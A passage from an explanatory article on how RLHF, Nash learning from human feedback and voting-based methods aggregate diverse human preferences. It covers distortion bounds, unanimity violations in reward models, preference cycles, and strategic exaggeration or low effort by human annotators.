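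(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This minimum is about 2.5 when β is 5, 5 when β is 10 and 10 when β is 20. With no limit on drift, RLHF has a higher worst case. It is at least about β when β is large, or roughly twice the minimum, and at most the square of the minimum.

Asking each person for more comparisons doesn't improve the guarantee for RLHF, which ignores who made which comparison, but it could help other methods. Halpern and colleagues describe research in which two comparisons per person were enough, under certain conditions, to work out what types of people a population contains. How long someone takes to choose can also indicate how strongly they feel.

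### The dispute over RLHF

The most alarming result in Gölz and colleagues concerns RLHF with a limit on how far the policy may drift from the starting model. Its distortion can then grow exponentially with β. Here is a hypothetical example that follows their proof, with β at 10:

| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person in 1,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

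C appears in the developer's comparisons 2,000 times as often as A or B. But the starting model writes C so rarely that the limit on drift effectively rules it out, leaving the policy with A and B. A is worth about 100 times as much as B on average, but B gets the higher score. B beats C about ten times in 10,000 and A only about six, because the few people who like B choose it almost every time. People would choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, but the data contains too few comparisons between the two to change the scores.

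In 2026 Oko, Ulichney, Haghtalab and a fourth researcher published a more favourable analysis, *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They attribute the exponential growth to the mismatch between the answers people compare and the answers the starting model writes. They study a version of RLHF that clips the rewards and find that, for a representative range of limits on drift, its distortion grows roughly in proportion to β × B, where B is a bound on the logarithm of the mismatch. The logarithm is about 3 if the comparisons include an answer 20 times as often as the starting model writes it, and only about 10 if they include it 20,000 times as often.

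When the compared answers come from the starting model, the distortion is proportional to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open. The two papers' results therefore differ mainly because they assume different sources for the compared answers. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls the loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

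The 2026 paper's conclusion seems fair for a developer who has contractors rank its own models' answers, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. It is less reassuring for a developer who trains on a public dataset of other models' answers. Both papers also judge a policy by its average utility, so a policy with low distortion can still serve a minority badly.

A direct vote between two finished policies avoids this mismatch because people compare the same options the developer is choosing between. The mismatch can return if a developer trains on predicted votes, as in Democratic AI, where virtual players voted on rules that nobody had yet played under.

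### A policy that no other policy beats

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues find that this method achieves exactly the minimum distortion.

When majorities form a cycle, the policy has to randomise. Suppose people prefer curry to soup by 55 to 45, soup to pizza by 60 to 40, and pizza to curry by 65 to 35. A policy that always served soup would lose to one that always served curry, and every other fixed choice would also lose to one of the alternatives. But a policy that serves curry a third of the time, soup half the time and pizza a sixth of the time ties with every alternative. Against curry, for example, it falls 5 points below an even split in the half of cases where it serves soup, which is offset by being 15 points above in the sixth where it serves pizza. Voting theorists call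 this mixture a maximal lottery. If one answer beats all the others, no mixing is necessary.

Computing the mixture is easy for three dinners but not for every text a chatbot could write. Halpern and colleagues explain that developers instead approximate it through self-play, training a policy against earlier versions of itself.

The proof of the guarantee is short. For any two policies x and y, Gölz and colleagues show that

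(x's win rate against y) − ½ ≤ β × (¼ × U_x − ℓ × U_y)

where U is a policy's average utility and ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β. Let x be the Nash policy and y the best permitted policy. Because nothing beats the Nash policy, the left side can't be negative, so ¼ × U_x must be at least ℓ × U_y. When β is 10, ℓ is about 0.05, and the Nash policy delivers at least a fifth of the best average utility. This holds however often each pair appears in the data, provided that there are enough comparisons to estimate every win rate.

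Voters in Nash learning judge single answers, even though the method looks like an election between policies. No voter compares a chatbot that gives hundreds of bakeries the same name with one that varies its suggestions.

Real populations may also be much easier to serve than the worst case. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. They assumed that nobody made mistakes, a case in which the theory gives no guarantee. They measured distortion in six overlapping groups, such as people with children and people who work from home. For the worst-served group in each test, distortion under Nash learning averaged only 1.28. However, choosing a coffee at random gave 1.12, so the worst-served group did worse when the choice was learned from the whole population.

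Brodkey and colleagues' own method reduced the figure to 1.08 by giving different groups different mixtures of coffees. The possible gain is clearest when half the users value only one answer and half value only another. Any single policy then gives users an average value of 0.5, while one that answers according to the user's group can give 1. But the developer has to define the groups in advance. In the coffee study, the researchers chose them by judgement after looking at part of the data.

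### When a reward model overrules everyone

One of Arrow's conditions, called unanimity or Pareto optimality, is that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the collective ranking must place it higher. A reward model that can give each answer any score meets this condition, but real reward models calculate scores from features that many answers share. In 2024 Ge and others proved that a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features can violate unanimity. According to Halpern and colleagues, the result covers the Bradley-Terry loss and a broad family of similar losses.

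Their counterexample works as follows, with the features named here for illustration. Suppose two-thirds of annotators like answers that are detailed and warm, weighting the two equally, and the rest care only about brevity. Three answers have these features:

| Answer | Detail | Warmth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

The larger group ranks A first, B second and C third, and the smaller group ranks them in reverse, so every pair splits two to one. The best-fitting scores put A as far above B as B is above C. Going from A to B removes one unit of detail, while going from B to C removes one unit of detail and one of warmth. These two steps can lower the score by the same amount only if the reward model gives warmth no weight.

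Adding a near copy of each answer hardly changes the best fit. The copy of C is 0.01 units less detailed and 0.02 units warmer than C. Both groups prefer the copy, one for its warmth and the other for its brevity, but the reward model scores it lower than C because it has less detail.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that the violation can still occur with two more flexible kinds of reward model, polynomials of any fixed degree and simple neural networks of any fixed width, given suitable limits on the networks' parameters. They had more success with changing the data. Under some further assumptions, a weighted sum of features satisfies unanimity if the differences between compared answers are all the same size and point equally in every direction. Even then, it can disagree with majority preferences that form a consistent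 ranking. Real comparisons are unlikely to be so evenly spread, but a developer might be able to select or reweight them to come closer.

The practical harm is uncertain. In the example, the answers that the reward model misorders are almost identical, so choosing the wrong one would do little harm. Hollender and Kraiczy also point out that large groups of annotators are rarely unanimous. They think the condition matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles. In that case, an answer could be less helpful and more toxic than another and still get a higher score.

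A direct majority vote on whole policies doesn't have this problem, because a policy that everyone prefers to another beats it. A model that predicts votes from shared features could still get the result wrong.

### Near-duplicate answers

A language model often words the same answer in several ways, and this can change which answer a reward model favours. In the stop sign example, the list of tools (A) wins 60 per cent of its comparisons on average, and the polite refusal (B) wins 70 per cent because it always beats the insulting refusal (C).

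Suppose the model writes three more versions of B, and annotators are evenly split between any two versions. A still wins 60 per cent of the time against every rival. Each version of B now wins 40 per cent against A, 50 per cent against each of the other three versions and 100 per cent against C, an average of 58. The list of tools has therefore overtaken the polite refusal, although no annotator has changed their mind. This reversal follows from the link between RLHF and the Borda count.

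Developers can remove exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to identify. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and others that weights each answer by how much of the space of possible answers lies closer to it than to any other candidate, so answers in a crowded area count for less. The developer still has to decide how to measure closeness. Two replies to a bereaved user might differ by one sentence about God, which some annotators would consider trivial and others essential. Exact copies don't affect maximal lotteries, but even very close paraphrases can.

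If an election among many policies uses the Borda count, whoever draws up the ballot could help a policy by adding several slightly worse versions of it, since it would collect points for beating each one. This can't happen in a vote between two policies, because no others can be added.

### How likely cycles are

No set of scores can fit a cycle of preferences. Suppose the housemates prefer curry to soup, soup to pizza, and pizza to curry, each by two to one. Each dinner's score would have to exceed the score of the dinner it beats by log 2, so curry would have to score higher than itself.

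Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that a cycle like this can make a more detailed reward model fit worse in one respect. A crude model may give curry and pizza the same score because it can't distinguish them, so the cycle doesn't arise. Once a finer model distinguishes them, no set of scores can satisfy all three majorities. In experiments with synthetic data and three real datasets, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

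Dong and colleagues also cite a 2025 result by Liu and others that the probability of a cycle in annotators' preferences approaches one exponentially fast as the number of annotators grows. This can't be true of every population, because Black's theorem rules out cycles in some, such as housemates who disagree only about how hot the curry should be. A cycle among poor answers also does little harm if another answer beats all of them.

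Whole policies can form cycles too, as the chatbots with brief and detailed styles did. Koster and colleagues found no cycles among their sharing rules, but those rules all came from one formula with two adjustable settings.

According to Dong and colleagues, Xiao and others proved in 2025 that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities, and chooses the Condorcet winner if there is one, when a single person labels each comparison. The assumption is realistic, since OpenAI had only one person label most of InstructGPT's comparisons. But the recorded majority for each pair is then just one person's choice. In the stop sign example, where people prefer A to B by 60 to 40, a randomly chosen annotator would pick B four times in ten, so RLHF could match every label and still go against most of the population.

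### Exaggeration and its remedies

An annotator can exaggerate her preferences even if she can only choose between two options. In the earlier example, one food pantry is near and the other is far but needier. Suppose three people's models give travel time weights of −2, −2 and −4 and agree on the other factors. If the charity averaged these weights, the far pantry would score 0.3 higher. The third person, a dispatcher, prefers the near one. She could choose the closer recipient in every comparison, even when she preferred the farther one, until her fitted weight reached −10. The near pantry would then score 0.3 higher.

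The food donation service avoided this by having each person's model vote. The far pantry wins by two votes to one, however extreme the dispatcher's weight is. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this result for choices between two options. If people's utilities are weighted sums of features, and a vote on each choice counts only which side they take, the method is strategy-proof, meaning nobody can gain by lying.

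Kleine Buening and others propose another method, Median-of-MLEs, which is approximately strategy-proof. It uses a median of fitted estimates instead of an average. The median of −2, −2 and −4 is −2, and it stays at −2 if the dispatcher exaggerates.

Both remedies can produce worse results because they discard strength of feeling. The dispatcher might honestly have a weight of −10 because she knows that volunteers are about to quit over long drives. Under a vote or a median, her weight has the same effect as an exaggerated one. In the college example, a strategy-proof majority vote leaves out the grant and delivers a fifth of the best average utility, even when users make no mistakes.

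Honest voting is harder to secure with three or more options. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that under any voting rule that doesn't use chance and lets at least three options win, someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences, unless one person always decides the result. This applies to votes on answers and on whole policies.

One solution is a random dictatorship, which draws one person at random and follows her preferences, so a false report could only hurt her. The lottery in the investment game, which drew one player's ballot, was an example. For the college chatbot, a random dictatorship would include the grant a fifth of the time. The average utility would be 0.072 and the distortion 2.8, which is better than majority rule but far from the best policy. A random dictatorship also never chooses a compromise that is nobody's favourite.

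Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single model can have the same expected effect on everyone as a random dictatorship. They also show that ordinary pooled RLHF produces such a model if annotators always choose what they prefer and each annotator's share of the labels is the same for every question. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer A to B, A wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, and a model that gives A 60 per cent of the time acts as a randomly drawn annotator would.

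In their analysis, however, the model chooses between two options with the probabilities that its fitted scores imply. InstructGPT's training had such a weak penalty for drift that even a slight preference for A could make the model give A nearly every time, so annotators who train a chatbot this way can't count on the protection of a random dictatorship.

### Annotators who don't try

Strategy-proof rules give people no reason to lie, but they don't make anyone read the answers. A developer could pay annotators more when they agree with one another, but annotators who all chose the longer answer without reading either would still collect the bonus. Paying for agreement also penalises honest people with unusual views, such as an annotator who prefers a religious reply when most others want a secular one.

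Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, try to design payments that reward annotators for both effort and honesty. One of their conditions is that annotators shouldn't be able to settle into a stable pattern of uninformed answers. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, but say only that they "hope to prove" it meets their conditions.

People who vote on whole policies may have more reason to choose carefully than people who compare single answers. Each player in the investment game had a one-in-four chance of deciding which rule she would play under next, with her own money at stake. That incentive shrinks as the electorate grows. If a million people voted on a chatbot's policy by the same lottery, each would have a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the result, and little reason to compare the candidates carefully.
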